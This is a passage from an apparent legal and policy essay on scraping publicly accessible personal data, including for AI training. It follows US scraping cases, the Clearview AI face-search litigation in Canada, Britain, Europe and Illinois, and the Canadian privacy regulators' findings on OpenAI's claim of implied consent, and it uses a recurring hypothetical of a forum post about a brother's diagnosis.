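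The court was guessing about half a billion LinkedIn users, none of whom was a party to the case. *The Great Scrape* quotes a passage in which the court began with the privacy interests of "some users" and then restated them as "LinkedIn's interest in preventing hiQ from scraping those profiles". The court concluded that hiQ's interest in staying in business mattered more.

### Meta v. Bright Data

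Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sued the Israeli scraping company Bright Data in 2023. Meta had once been its customer. Meta claimed that Bright Data had broken the terms of service it accepted when it opened accounts, and did not rely on the hacking law. In January 2024 Judge Edward Chen, who had also handled the hiQ case at trial level, ruled for Bright Data on this claim. He read the terms as covering what people do as users of the sites, which did not include collecting public pages while logged out. Meta lacked adequate evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in. It dropped the rest of the case a month later.

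Under the two cases, collecting pages that need no password is probably not hacking in the Ninth Circuit, and a website's terms may not apply to a scraper that never logs in. Neither point depends on whether the people on those pages wanted their data collected.

The LinkedIn members whose profiles hiQ scraped could not easily have joined the lawsuit. The federal hacking law mainly protects whoever runs the computer, and a user agreement is a contract between the platform and the account holder. A member who sued hiQ would have needed a claim of her own, and Solove and Hartzog explain why the traditional privacy claims are unlikely to work. Intrusion upon seclusion will probably fail because the page is public. Public disclosure of private facts requires someone to spread the information widely, whereas a scraper may only collect it. Appropriation of a name or likeness is mostly about advertising.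 Illinois, however, lets people sue over biometric data, which made possible some of the American litigation against the facial recognition company Clearview AI.

Courts can apply the idea that there is no privacy in public very broadly. Xiao describes a case in which a woman sued over a photograph of her kissing a man in a bathroom stall. The court rejected her public disclosure claim because she had kissed him in public before.

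### The case for open access

The business coalition in California bases its case on free speech. It argues that a person can keep information private by choosing who sees it, but once the information has lawfully become public, the First Amendment protects other people's interest in receiving and using it, whatever the topic. On this view, if the government could decide which public facts people may collect, it could prevent them from finding out things that powerful people would rather hide.

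This principle has protected journalists even when the reasons for privacy were very strong. In *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn*, a television station broadcast a rape victim's name, which it had found in public court records. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.*, a newspaper published another victim's name from a police report. The Supreme Court ruled for the press both times.

A search engine could not index the web if it needed permission from everyone named on it. Researchers need access to public data too, especially when the company they are studying would refuse permission. Hong and colleagues had to download millions of strangers' pictures to audit CommonPool, and they did not ask the people in them.

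Defenders also worry about competition. The Ninth Circuit warned in the hiQ case that platforms could create "information monopolies" if they were allowed to decide who may collect public data that the platforms use but don't own. Zyte's chief legal officer made a similar objection to the European proposals on robots.txt.

These arguments are strongest when someone wants to learn or report a fact, and less convincing when a company wants to copy everything and sell what it makes from the copies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says that the public's right to information about its government does not guarantee "the ability to monetize personal information". But journalists and search engines also make money from personal information, so a commercial motive can't distinguish good scraping from bad.

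### Why exposure may not end a privacy interest

*The Great Scrape* argues that scraping personal data conflicts with nearly all of the fair information principles, which American officials first set out in 1973 and which underlie most privacy laws. Ana's post illustrates this conflict.

- *Transparency and consent:* nobody told her or Ben about the copying or asked for permission.
- *Purpose specification:* the dataset's publisher collected the post without deciding what it was for, and developers can use it for things the forum never had in mind.
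- *Data minimisation:* the crawler took the whole thread, whether or not anyone needed it.
- *Individual rights:* neither of them can look up, correct or delete the copies.
- *Onward transfer:* the publisher lets anyone download the data, without checking who they are or making them promise anything.
- *Security:* a forum that promises to protect its members' data but lets any program take it has left "the back door wide open".

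Scrapers reply that these principles don't apply to public information. Solove and Hartzog answer that the Supreme Court has recognised privacy interests in such information. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), a journalist asked the FBI for a man's "rap sheet", a list of arrests, charges and convictions. Much of the information on a rap sheet is also in public records, but these are scattered among courthouses and police stations across the country. The Court held that the FBI could refuse, because the effort needed to find all those records gave the man a "practical obscurity" that a single FBI file would have destroyed.

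State courts have used similar reasoning about surveillance. In a Massachusetts case described by Xiao, the state's highest court accepted that police may look at any license plate on the road, but said that a large enough network of cameras could reveal all of a driver's movements, which nobody knowingly exposes. It decided that four cameras on two bridges were too few to do this.

The idea applies quite well to Ana's forum. Ben's neighbours could have read the post, but they would have had to find the forum and then the thread. Most of them would never have done so, and Ana may have been relying on this without thinking about it.

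Practical obscurity is a weaker argument against training than against some other uses of scraped data. The FBI's file gathered information about one man under his name. A training dataset places Ben's diagnosis among billions of other pages, where it may be harder to find than it was on the forum, and a model trained on the dataset may never repeat the diagnosis. A tool that finds every page about a named person, or every photograph of a face, removes obscurity much more directly.

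*Reporters Committee* was about what the government must release under a freedom of information law, and the number-plate case was about police searches. Neither ruling prevents a private company from collecting what is already on the web.

### A public-interest test

Solove and Hartzog oppose a ban on scraping because it would cripple search and archiving, deprive journalists and researchers of a way to hold companies to account, and hold back AI. They also don't want websites to shut scrapers out completely, since this would divide the internet into "walled gardens". They don't think consent can solve the problem either, because nobody could obtain it from so many people.

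They propose to treat scraping personal data as a form of surveillance and to require a legitimate basis for it. Under their proposal, the law would encourage scraping in the public interest, restrict harmful or risky uses, and require websites to protect their users' data from scrapers. This would presumably allow someone to audit a dataset, but not to compile a list of people with Alzheimer's disease for sale. Mahoney reports that California's privacy agency has recently acted against a data broker for selling such lists.

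Between these extremes, the test is as vague as contextual integrity, and a judge could again defend either answer about training on Ana's forum. A journalist who had to satisfy the test before investigating a rich company would face the same uncertainty while arguing against the company's lawyers.

Free speech law may be a bigger obstacle. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that prohibited the sale of doctors' prescribing records for marketing but allowed it for other purposes, such as education. The Assembly committee thought the case had little relevance to SB 435, which did not discriminate between speakers or subjects. A public-interest test would discriminate, because it is meant to treat a university and a marketing company differently when they copy the same page. Its defenders could answer that scraping is conduct rather than speech, in which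 case courts would be less strict, but Xiao considers this question open.

The test also gives Ana no say, because her objection would not matter if a court found that training on her forum was in the public interest. Solove and Hartzog can reply that she has no say now either, and that a rule that stops the worst uses is better than a choice she isn't offered.

Xiao is less willing to give up on consent, and argues that scrapers should have to notify people and get their opt-in consent before collecting their data, with websites playing an active part. This might work for a company that wants data from one social network, because the network can message its users. It is hard to see how it could work for a crawl of the whole web. Xiao's proposal also covers only information that identifies the person who posted it, so it would not protect Ben.

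### Bills in Congress

In 2024 two Democratic senators introduced the AI CONSENT Act, which would have required companies to get people's informed consent before training AI on their data. It lapsed when that Congress ended. On 21 July 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a broader bill. The U.S. Senate's *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025) would create a federal right to sue anyone who collects, uses or sells a person's data "without express, prior consent".

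Axios (2025) reports that the bill would also bar AI companies from training on copyrighted works and require companies seeking consent to disclose which third parties would get the data. People could sue for money and court orders. AGORA's *S2367 AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act 2025*, a summary in a database of AI laws, adds that companies could not use an arbitration clause agreed in advance to keep such claims out of court, and that states could keep stronger laws. In a statement from Senator Hawley's office, Blumenthal said people need their own legal tools and should not have to rely on "government enforcement alone".

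Requiring express prior consent for scraped data would come close to the ban that Solove and Hartzog reject. A developer can't ask Ana or Ben for consent before its crawler has found the post, and usually can't ask them afterwards. It would have to remove personal data before using a page, use only sources that had obtained consent, or risk being sued.

ITIF wants Congress to pass a much weaker law, similar to those most states already have. People could opt out of the collection of most personal data, and companies would need consent only for sensitive data. The law would not let individuals sue, and it would not limit companies to the purposes for which they collected the data.

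The Senate sent Hawley and Blumenthal's bill to its Judiciary Committee on the day they introduced it, and AGORA's summary, based on a copy from January 2026, lists it as not enacted. It will lapse too unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

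## Clearview AI and photographs from public pages

Clearview AI, an American company, sells police a search engine for faces. An officer uploads a picture of an unknown person and gets back other pictures that may show the same person, with links to the web pages where they appeared. To build it, Clearview copied billions of photographs from public pages without asking the people in them. Most of those photographs had been hard to find in practice, and a face search makes them easy to find. Canadian regulators found the practice unlawful in 2021. When Clearview challenged the order against it in Alberta, a judge had to decide whether using a photograph from a public page requires consent.

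### From a photograph to a search result

According to the British Upper Tribunal's ruling in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), Clearview's crawlers search the public web for human faces and copy each picture they find, along with other information. Software then measures the face and produces a faceprint, a list of numbers that is much the same for any two photographs of one person. When a customer uploads a picture, the system makes a faceprint from it and searches its database for similar ones.

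Suppose that Ana puts a photograph of Ben on her blog without a caption, so a search for his name would not find it. If a camera films Ben near a demonstration, an officer can upload a frame from the video to Clearview and may get a link to Ana's blog. From there the officer can learn who Ana is and, if she uses the same username on the patient forum, find Ben's diagnosis with one more search. The system may also mistake Ben for someone the police are looking for, and the link could then lead them to question him about a crime he knows nothing about.

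### Why nobody in the photographs knew

Clearview had no dealings with the people whose photographs it collected and did not tell them it was doing so. Many of them had not posted the pictures themselves, and some were children. Police forces, including the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), were using the service before the public learned of it from a *New York Times* article in January 2020. By the time the Canadian regulators reported, the database held more than 3 billion images.

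People could learn from the article that Clearview existed, but not whether they were in its database. It also came too late for anyone to act on. As Scassa explains in *New Clearview AI Decision has Implications for OpenAI Investigation*, Clearview kept faceprints even after the original pictures had disappeared from the web. A faceprint has no name attached, so a person who wants hers removed has to give the company a photograph to match against it.

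The federal, Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec privacy commissioners investigated Clearview jointly, and the company stopped offering its service in Canada in July 2020. In February 2021 the commissioners reported that Clearview had collected, used and disclosed personal information without consent, for a purpose no reasonable person would consider appropriate. They recommended that it stay out of Canada, stop collecting images of people there and delete those it had. Clearview did not accept the recommendations. Unlike the federal commissioner, the three provincial commissioners can issue binding orders, and each issued one, including Alberta OIPC's *Order P2021-12* (2021).

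### Clearview's defence

Clearview has a stronger case than the simple claim that anyone may use public photographs. Anyone could have opened every picture in its database. A police officer with unlimited time could have searched the same pages by hand, and few people would say the officer needed permission from those pictured. The people pictured could also have used privacy settings, as many others did. Alberta's privacy law allows organisations to use "publicly available" information without consent, and Clearview argued that this includes public web pages.

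The company also argued that its service is expression because it tells customers where else a face appears, and that it has to gather the pictures first, much as a journalist has to collect documents before writing. The Supreme Court of Canada had held in *R v Sharpe* that the constitution protects even the possession of expressive material, because possessing it is closely connected to thinking and forming opinions. In 2013 the same court struck down an earlier version of Alberta's privacy law because it prevented a union from filming people who crossed a picket line. Clearview could argue that requiring consent from billions of people would in practice ban it from collecting pictures they have published, and that if a union can film strangers in public to make its point, the government needs a very good reason for such a ban.

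The argument about the officer with unlimited time has a gap, though, because Ana published a photograph of Ben and nobody published the measurements of his face. Clearview made those measurements, and its customers could not find him without them. Illinois law depends on this distinction between a photograph and the measurements taken from it, although Alberta's did not.

### The consent rule in Alberta

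Justice Colin Feasby of Alberta's Court of King's Bench decided the challenge in May 2025, in *Clearview AI v Alberta* (2025 ABKB 287). The account below describes the law after his decision but before the appeal court ruled in December 2026.

Under Alberta's *Personal Information Protection Act* (PIPA), an organisation needs a person's consent to collect, use or disclose information about them, unless an exception applies. The organisation's purpose must also be one that "a reasonable person would consider appropriate in the circumstances". Feasby called these two requirements a belt and suspenders, because the second still protects people if the first does not.

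The exception for publicly available information is in a regulation made under the Act. It covers information in a publication, "including, but not limited to, a magazine, book or newspaper", on paper or online. The publication must be available to the public, and it must be reasonable to assume that the person the information is about provided it.

The Alberta commissioner read this as excluding social media. Clearview pointed to the words "but not limited to", which on their face leave the list open. The federal regulation has no such words, so Clearview had a better argument in Alberta than under PIPEDA. Feasby only had to decide whether the commissioner's reading was reasonable, not which reading was best, and he held that it was reasonable. Privacy rights have a "quasi-constitutional" status in Canada, so exceptions to them should be narrow. When general words come with a list of examples,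 courts often limit them to things of the same kind. Magazines, books and newspapers generally have editors and are sold to the public, as the law firm McCarthy Tétrault summarises the point, while Ana's blog has no editor and is free to read.

On that reading, Clearview needed consent and didn't have it. The company then argued that a law with so narrow an exception was unconstitutional.

### Freedom of expression and the comparison with Google

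Section 2(b) of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects expression. Feasby agreed with Clearview that this protection can cover scraping by a bot if the scraping is part of a process that conveys meaning to someone. Clearview had left Canada and its customers were now all elsewhere, which complicated its claim. But it had sold its service in Alberta before and could do so again, so he found that the law restricted its expression there.

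A Canadian government can justify a limit on expression if the limit passes a four-part test from *R v Oakes* (1986). The law must pursue a pressing objective, use means rationally connected to that objective, restrict the right no more than necessary, and have benefits that outweigh the harm. Clearview conceded the first two parts, accepting that giving people some control over their information is a pressing objective and that requiring consent is a rational way to do it. Feasby decided the other two, necessity and balance, mostly by looking at Google.

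The exception depends on where information comes from, not how it is used. A search engine that indexes pictures of Albertans takes them from the same pages as Clearview. If social media and ordinary websites are not "publications", the search engine also needs consent from everyone pictured. The commissioner replied that website operators can opt out of Google's index, whereas Clearview offered nobody a choice. Feasby accepted this difference, but it did not help Google under PIPA, because the Act requires consent and the chance to opt out is not consent. Feasby concluded that the rule was too broad because it restricted a tool that Albertans rely on for their own expression, without a good enough reason (quoted in Sookman, 2025).

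A Canadian court can find a law too broad even if a narrower one could have forbidden what the challenger did. Clearview therefore won this part of the case because of how the law affected someone else's business.

Feasby also said that a reasonable person who posts a picture without using privacy settings expects search engines to find it, and sometimes posts it for that reason. This resembles the argument that posting implies consent, but he used it to argue that consent should be unnecessary. The claim is plausible for search engines, but it does not support the idea that people who posted holiday pictures in 2012 expected a company to measure their faces, and Feasby did not suggest that it did.

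### The words he struck out

Feasby removed the list of examples, "including, but not limited to, magazines, books, and newspapers", from the regulation. This left "publication" with its ordinary meaning, which he took to be "something that has been intentionally made public". Pictures and personal information posted without privacy settings would count as publications, and organisations could use them without consent. He chose this remedy because it departed least from what the legislature intended, and added that the government could easily amend the regulation if it disagreed.

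Feasby's remedy goes further than his reasoning. He objected that the exception depended only on the source of the information, so it treated search engines and face databases alike. His version still depends only on the source, and it now exempts both from the consent rule. An exception for search engines alone would have met his concern about Google, although a judge may have good reason to leave such drafting to the government.

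He also left in place the requirement about who provided the information. Ana's pictures of herself meet it, but her picture of Ben may not, because a photograph of a man on his sister's blog is not obviously something he supplied. Scassa, a Canadian law professor, points out that the web is full of pictures from parties and family events, as well as gossip, accusations and images posted against the subject's will. As with CommonPool, a company could not tell which pictures their subjects had supplied without checking each one, so even the wider exception, read strictly, excludes much of a large crawl.

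### Why the order survived

Clearview still lost, because it also needed a reasonable purpose. Feasby upheld the commissioner's conclusion that it had none. The commissioner had relied on the size of the collection, the inclusion of children, the permanence of the faceprints and the commercial motive. The company's purpose was also unrelated to why people had shared their photographs, and it could seriously harm those people.

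Feasby wrote that where people post pictures for friends and family, it may be relevant that another party is making money from the pictures. He did not think a commercial purpose is unreasonable in itself; by that standard, Google's purpose would have been unreasonable too. He stressed that each organisation's purpose has to be judged separately, so a finding against Clearview "does not threaten the operations of the internet".

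He left the commissioner's order in force and gave Clearview 50 days to report on its progress in stopping its collection of Albertans' faces and deleting those it had. On his reasoning, a company that has no duty to ask people for consent can still be forbidden to use their pictures. Such a ban protects Ben better than a consent rule nobody follows, since it doesn't depend on his finding out about the database. But it also takes the decision away from him. If a regulator had thought Clearview's purpose reasonable, Ben's objection would not have mattered, at least for pictures he had posted himself.

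### The appeals in Canada

Clearview appealed, but on 4 December 2026 the Alberta Court of Appeal upheld the findings that PIPA applied to the company and that it had no reasonable purpose, as Mach (2026) reports in *Alberta Court of Appeal rules Clearview AI breached privacy law*. Clearview had argued that a provincial law could not apply to an American company with no Canadian customers. The court answered that Clearview had marketed and sold its service in Alberta until July 2020, and that its method of collection could not avoid Albertans' faces.

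British Columbia's Court of Appeal had dismissed a similar appeal on 18 February 2026, according to BLG's *Beyond BC* (2026). In December 2024, the lower court had upheld the provincial commissioner's order without rewriting the exception for public information. For a time, a selfie on an open page therefore needed consent in British Columbia but not in Alberta, although neither province allowed Clearview to use it. Quebec's commissioner also won in court in 2026.

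In litigation in Illinois, Clearview agreed to take steps to stop collecting the faces of people who live there and to block customers from searching for them. Canadian Lawyer reports that when British Columbia's commissioner later asked about similar steps for the province, the company said it could not take them and did not explain why. The reason may be technical, since a company that scrapes the whole web can't tell from a face where the person lives. If so, the Illinois promise must be hard to keep as well.

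Clearview also faces a proposed class action in Quebec from a photographer who says it infringed copyright by copying pictures without permission. Such a claim belongs to whoever took the picture, so Ana could join the action over the photograph on her blog, but Ben could not join just because his face is in the database.

### Fines in Europe and the British dispute

The GDPR has no general exemption for public data, so it applied to the photographs even if they were "publicly available". It also gives special protection to biometric data used to identify people. The Italian, Greek and French regulators each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. All four found that it had no legal ground for its database. In 2023 the French regulator added €5.2 million because Clearview had not shown that it was complying. Collecting money from a company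 with no office in the EU is difficult, and Clearview called the Dutch decision unenforceable. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers, arguing that it had ignored the regulators.

Britain's Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022 for scraping pictures of UK residents into a searchable database, and served it with an enforcement notice. Clearview appealed, and in 2023 a tribunal ruled that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction because Clearview's customers were foreign police and government agencies. The Upper Tribunal reversed this in October 2025, accepting three of the Commissioner's four grounds of appeal, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

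Clearview took the case to the Court of Appeal, which listed a three-day hearing from 19 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, describes the arguments as the campaign group Privacy International summarised them for the court. The GDPR applies to a company outside the UK if its use of data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. Clearview denies that it monitors anyone. It says that if its customers do, they are acting as foreign states and are outside British law, and that its service to them should be exempt too. Privacy International answers that only states can claim state immunity, and that a private contractor does not acquire it by having police as customers.

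Clearview has also argued that an order to delete data could end its business, as Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. That may well be true if it can't tell which faces are British. But it is a weak reason to let the company keep the faces, since it chose to collect them without recording whose they were.

### Written consent in Illinois

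The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 avoids most of these arguments. Before a private company collects a biometric identifier, such as a face scan, it must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, why and for how long, and obtain their written release. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one.

The duty applies to measuring the face, whether the photograph was public or private. Clearview's comparison with a patient police officer therefore fails in Illinois, because the officer looks at pictures without making faceprints. Clearview raised free speech in Illinois too, but in 2021 a state judge refused to dismiss the American Civil Liberties Union's claim on that ground.

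A federal class action in Chicago combined claims from Illinois with others from around the country. Clearview had far too little money to pay the sums the Act allows, so the lawyers negotiated an unusual settlement. Under its terms, described in Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Privacy Equity Deal Could Collapse on Process Issue* (2026), the class would receive a stake of roughly 23 per cent in the company. This could turn into cash if Clearview went public, if it was liquidated, or if a court-appointed official sold the stake. The trial judge approved the settlement in March 2025.

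Two class members objected, with the support of the advocacy group Public Citizen. They argued that the deal made people endorse the activity they were suing over and might pay them nothing. The settlement did not order Clearview to stop, and the stake would be worth most if the company prospered, so people who had never agreed to be in the database would have gained a financial interest in its growth.

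On 13 July 2026 the federal appeals court set aside the approval and sent the case back to the trial court, in an opinion by Judge Hamilton, *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2026). According to the Illinois State Bar Association's summary (2026), the judges objected that the settlement treated groups of class members differently, while the nationwide class had no representatives of its own to bargain for it. They found nothing wrong in substance with paying in equity or with the lack of an order to stop. A separate suit in California, based partly on the state's constitution, is scheduled for a jury trial on 1 March 2027, according to Biometric Update.

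Illinois shows that a legislature can require real consent for data taken from public pages. In practice, the requirement bans databases like Clearview's, because the company had no way to contact the people in its pictures and ask for consent. Whether this is a drawback of the rule depends on how valuable one thinks such a database is.

### Faces and text

The case against Clearview is stronger than the case against most developers of language models, because Clearview's whole purpose is to let strangers identify people. A language model can work perfectly well without ever mentioning a particular person in its training data. A faceprint is also new information that people did not disclose by posting a photograph, and they can't change their faces as they can a username or a telephone number.

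A chatbot that searches the web when somebody types in Ben's full name, and assembles a profile from what it finds, does with names roughly what Clearview does with faces. The training dataset that contains Ana's post is less like Clearview, though it may hold Ben's diagnosis for just as long.

Developers gather text much as Clearview gathered photographs of faces, from pages that need no login and without telling the people concerned. If consent were the only issue, the developer who copied Ana's forum would be in no better position than Clearview.

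Under Feasby's approach, the outcome could depend on the developer's purpose. Scassa thinks it "entirely possible" that he would have found scraping for generative AI both exempt from consent and reasonable, given how widely people use these tools. Sookman reads the judgment in much the same way, provided that people would view the purpose as reasonable. Both are predictions, because Feasby did not discuss AI training. The comparison with Google is of limited help to developers, because a search engine sends readers to Ana's page, while a developer keeps a copy and need never send anyone there. That millions of people find chatbots useful also doesn't show what Ana expected when she posted. The four Canadian commissioners had to take a position on these issues in their investigation of OpenAI.

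## OpenAI's claim of implied consent in Canada

The four Canadian privacy regulators that had investigated Clearview (the federal regulator and those of Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec) began a joint investigation of ChatGPT in May 2023. OpenAI told them that people whose information it had scraped from public pages had given implied consent to its use in training. The regulators published their findings on 6 May 2026 in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026; PIPEDA Findings #2026-002). All four concluded that OpenAI had trained its early models without valid consent, but they disagreed about whether OpenAI can rely on implied consent now.

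### What the regulators examined

The investigation covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the language models that ran ChatGPT when the investigation began. The regulators interviewed OpenAI's staff and tested ChatGPT in a laboratory, but the company refused to let them inspect its systems, citing security and confidentiality. Much of what they report about the training data therefore comes from OpenAI itself.

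In pre-training, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text from a very large number of examples. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), more than 99 per cent of OpenAI's pre-training data came from publicly accessible sources. OpenAI licensed the rest from news outlets and other suppliers. The regulators could not verify these proportions.

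OpenAI left out pages behind logins and paywalls, pirated material and adult material. For GPT-4, it also removed sites that compile personal details, such as checkpeople.com. It did not screen out social media, children's websites or discussion forums, so a post like Ana's could easily have been in the data. The operator of her forum could not have refused OpenAI by name until August 2023, when GPTBot and its robots.txt rule were introduced. By then OpenAI had collected most of the public data for both models.

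The regulators accepted building a chatbot as an appropriate purpose, though they had not accepted Clearview's face search as one. They still found that OpenAI had collected too much personal information for that purpose, and rejected the company's description of this information as merely "incidental". But because the purpose was acceptable, the outcome depended much more on consent than it had in Clearview's case.

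### Publicly accessible and publicly available

Anyone can open Ana's forum without logging in, so her post is publicly accessible, but it may not be "publicly available" in the legal sense. Regulations under PIPEDA and the Acts in Alberta and British Columbia define that term, and an organisation needs no consent for information that fits the definition. British Columbia's regulation covers sources such as directories, registries and publications. The federal exception does not cover social media or professional profiles collected from public websites. Alberta's exception still applies only if it is reasonable to assume that the person described supplied the information, as it did in Clearview's case.

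OpenAI argued that the exception might cover some licensed datasets, such as those from news publishers, but did not claim it for the pages it had scraped. The regulators still explained why the exception would not have covered the scraped pages in general. The pages came from too wide a range of sources, and many contained information about people that someone else had posted. OpenAI also used the information for a purpose unrelated to why people had posted it.

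The regulators wrote that such information would "generally" fall outside the exception. They were right to qualify the claim, because some items in a large crawl will fall within the exception, as with CommonPool.

OpenAI had few ways other than implied consent to justify scraping personal data without asking people. PIPEDA has an exception for research, but OpenAI did not claim that it had scraped the web solely for research. The Act also does not let a company rely on legitimate interest, which European law allows.

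### OpenAI's reasons for inferring consent

OpenAI gave six reasons for relying on implied consent. It said that AI models have large benefits, that they need a great deal of text to learn how language works, and that nobody could identify and contact everyone mentioned in that text. It also said that it explains its practices in public documents such as its privacy policy, and that it takes measures to reduce the risk to people and does not use the data to build profiles of them. Finally, it believed the balance of interests favoured an opt-out.

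Only the point about public documents concerns what people knew. The others are reasons for letting OpenAI go ahead without asking, and most would fit easily into a European argument from legitimate interest. Someone who takes a neighbour's ladder to rescue a child from a roof may be right not to ask first, but the neighbour still hasn't agreed. OpenAI's reasons may likewise be good without showing that Ana consented.

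OpenAI also made a more relevant argument about expectations. It said that search engines, archives and researchers have crawled the web for decades, so people who post without restrictions know that strangers and their programs can read what they write. OpenAI cited the Alberta judge's remark about search engines in Clearview's case and argued that AI models also rely on public pages to do something useful for society. It thought it could reasonably assume that posts about other people had been published lawfully, and that anyone harmed by an unlawful post could use existing legal remedies.

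### Sensitive information and an unexpected use

The federal, Alberta and British Columbia regulators rejected the claim on two grounds. Under their joint guidelines, an organisation generally needs express consent if the information is sensitive or if the person would not reasonably expect the use.

They found that the training data "necessarily" included sensitive information, such as medical and financial details, religious and political beliefs, and information about children. They inferred this without seeing the data, but the inference was safe because the data consisted of trillions of words taken largely from the open web. OpenAI replied that a large dataset is not sensitive merely because it is large, and that nobody had indexed this one by person. Ben's diagnosis is still medical information, even if the lack of an index makes it harder to look him up.

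The argument about sensitivity rules out implied consent for Ben's diagnosis, but not for a toaster review that somebody posted under their own name. For the review, the regulators needed the argument about expectations.

The regulators reasoned that few people knew such models existed when OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and that nobody could have expected their posts, some of them decades old, to help build something they had never heard of. Search engines were already familiar and led readers to existing pages, whereas ChatGPT generated new text that could include false statements about real people. The regulators also saw no obvious connection between reviewing a product or chatting on a forum and training a model for a company the writer had never dealt with.

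They agreed that adults who post in public can expect less privacy, but did not accept that they can expect none. They noted that scraping takes away people's control over their own posts, and refused to presume that people had agreed to what others posted about them.

### What OpenAI told the public

OpenAI could have weakened the argument about expectations by telling people what it was doing. Its privacy policy did not mention training until June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release, when the company added a link to a help article. The article listed three sources of training data: "publicly available" information on the internet, information licensed from third parties, and information from users and human trainers.

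The regulators found that readers of this article would not necessarily realise that the training data included posts by them or about them on blogs, forums or social media, perhaps from many years earlier. The term "publicly available" may also have misled readers who knew Canadian privacy law, since most of this information did not meet the legal definition. More technical readers could not get the details from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 either, because the company withheld how it had built the dataset, citing competition and safety.

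OpenAI objected that more detail would burden developers and do little to help people exercise their rights. The regulators wanted a clear overview of the main kinds of content, not a list of every website. OpenAI has since agreed to say that it uses blogs and other public posts.

Ana would have had no reason to look for such a sentence. OpenAI suggested that news coverage of ChatGPT might have led people to its website. The regulators called this speculative and noted that anyone who visited because of the coverage would have arrived after OpenAI had collected their information.

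The three regulators concluded that even ChatGPT's users had received too little information. OpenAI trained on some of their chats and showed them a notice about this only once, when they first signed up or used the service. OpenAI reported that by October 2023 a negligible number of Canadian users had opted out. But until April 2024, users who opted out through their settings also lost their chat history, so the low number is poor evidence that the rest agreed. Ana's silence is even weaker evidence that she agreed, because she may never have used ChatGPT or seen the notice.

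### Why the outcomes differed

The regulators applied four different laws to the same facts. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* lists the outcomes.

| Regulator | What can count as consent without an express statement | Outcome on consent |
|---|---|---|
| Federal | A use that people would reasonably expect, if the information is not sensitive | Conditionally resolved |
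| British Columbia | Voluntarily giving the organisation information for an obvious purpose, or not objecting after a notice | Unresolved |
| Alberta | Voluntarily giving the organisation information for a purpose, where doing so is reasonable, or not objecting after a notice | Unresolved |
| Quebec | Providing information after a clear explanation of its use | Unresolved |

"Conditionally resolved" means that the federal regulator, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, found violations but expects the company's changes to correct them. OpenAI had retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025. It told the regulators that it had trained its current models with a new filter that masks names and other identifying details, and it promised to explain its practices more fully. The Office also thought that the public now understood AI better. It concluded that OpenAI may rely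 on implied consent for future models as long as the company significantly reduces the risk to privacy. The Office reached this conclusion by reading PIPEDA flexibly and weighing privacy against freedom of expression and the needs of business.

The four regulators had asked for much more. In their preliminary recommendations, they asked OpenAI, among other things, to stop collecting training data from sources with a lot of personal information, such as social media and forums, and to use personal information to train future models only if it had valid consent. OpenAI promised neither. The federal Office decided that what the company did offer would achieve the same aims.

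British Columbia and Alberta have more detailed rules. Both recognise implied consent when a person voluntarily gives an organisation information for a particular purpose. Ana gave her post to the forum, not to OpenAI, so that she could talk to other families. Ben gave nothing to the forum or OpenAI. An organisation can instead notify people and give them a reasonable opportunity to decline, but OpenAI had not notified anyone whose pages it scraped. The two provinces' regulators added that, under their Acts, a company cannot replace these steps with safeguards and "shifting societal expectations".

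They also stated that OpenAI "has not obtained, and cannot obtain" consent for its scraped data. Elsewhere they declined to rule on future models, so this finding strictly covers only models trained in the way that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were. Alberta's Act may still allow one way to obtain consent. If a person consents to one organisation disclosing information to another for a particular purpose, the Act treats this as consent to the second organisation's collection too. Ana's forum could therefore ask her whether it may pass her posts to AI developers, though it could not ask Ben.

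Quebec's privacy law exempts journalistic material that informs the public, and OpenAI first argued that this exemption covered its training activities in general. The province's regulator agreed that some licensed news might qualify, but rejected the wider claim because most of the web is not journalism, and because a program that generates statistically likely words does not follow the journalistic discipline of describing events accurately and fairly.

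The Quebec regulator was more open than British Columbia's or Alberta's to the idea that people can consent by posting. If a website has clearly told users that their posts will be public and that others may collect them to train AI, a user who then posts may well have consented. But OpenAI could not show which of its sources had told users this. The regulator recommended that OpenAI check, and said it should leave information out if it was unclear whether the person had agreed to publication. For children under 14, a parent or guardian generally has to consent. These checks would be manageable for a few large websites but very hard for a crawl that covers millions.

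### Whether masking names answers the objection

OpenAI's filter looks for details such as names, telephone numbers and home addresses, and masks them before training. It is supposed to distinguish private individuals from public figures, so that it masks Ben's name but not a politician's. OpenAI reported that after some training on a small part of a public test set, the filter detected 98 to 99 per cent of the personal details in the set. The test used artificial examples rather than real web pages, and the regulators did not run it themselves. Even a filter that detected 99 per cent of names would miss ten million in a collection of a billion.

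Suppose the filter does mask Ben's name. The training text now describes somebody's brother, who lives in a certain town and has a certain illness. If the illness is common, nobody can tell this is Ben, so the text no longer contains personal information about him, and OpenAI doesn't need his consent to train on it. This is a good answer to the complaint, but it doesn't show that Ben consented. If the illness is rare and the town small, his neighbours may still recognise him.

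The filter also runs only after OpenAI has collected the data, and PIPEDA requires consent for collection too. The regulators found that OpenAI keeps raw data for as long as it needs the data to train successive models, then moves unused datasets to a restricted archive. Ben's name and diagnosis could stay there for years, even if no model ever learned them.

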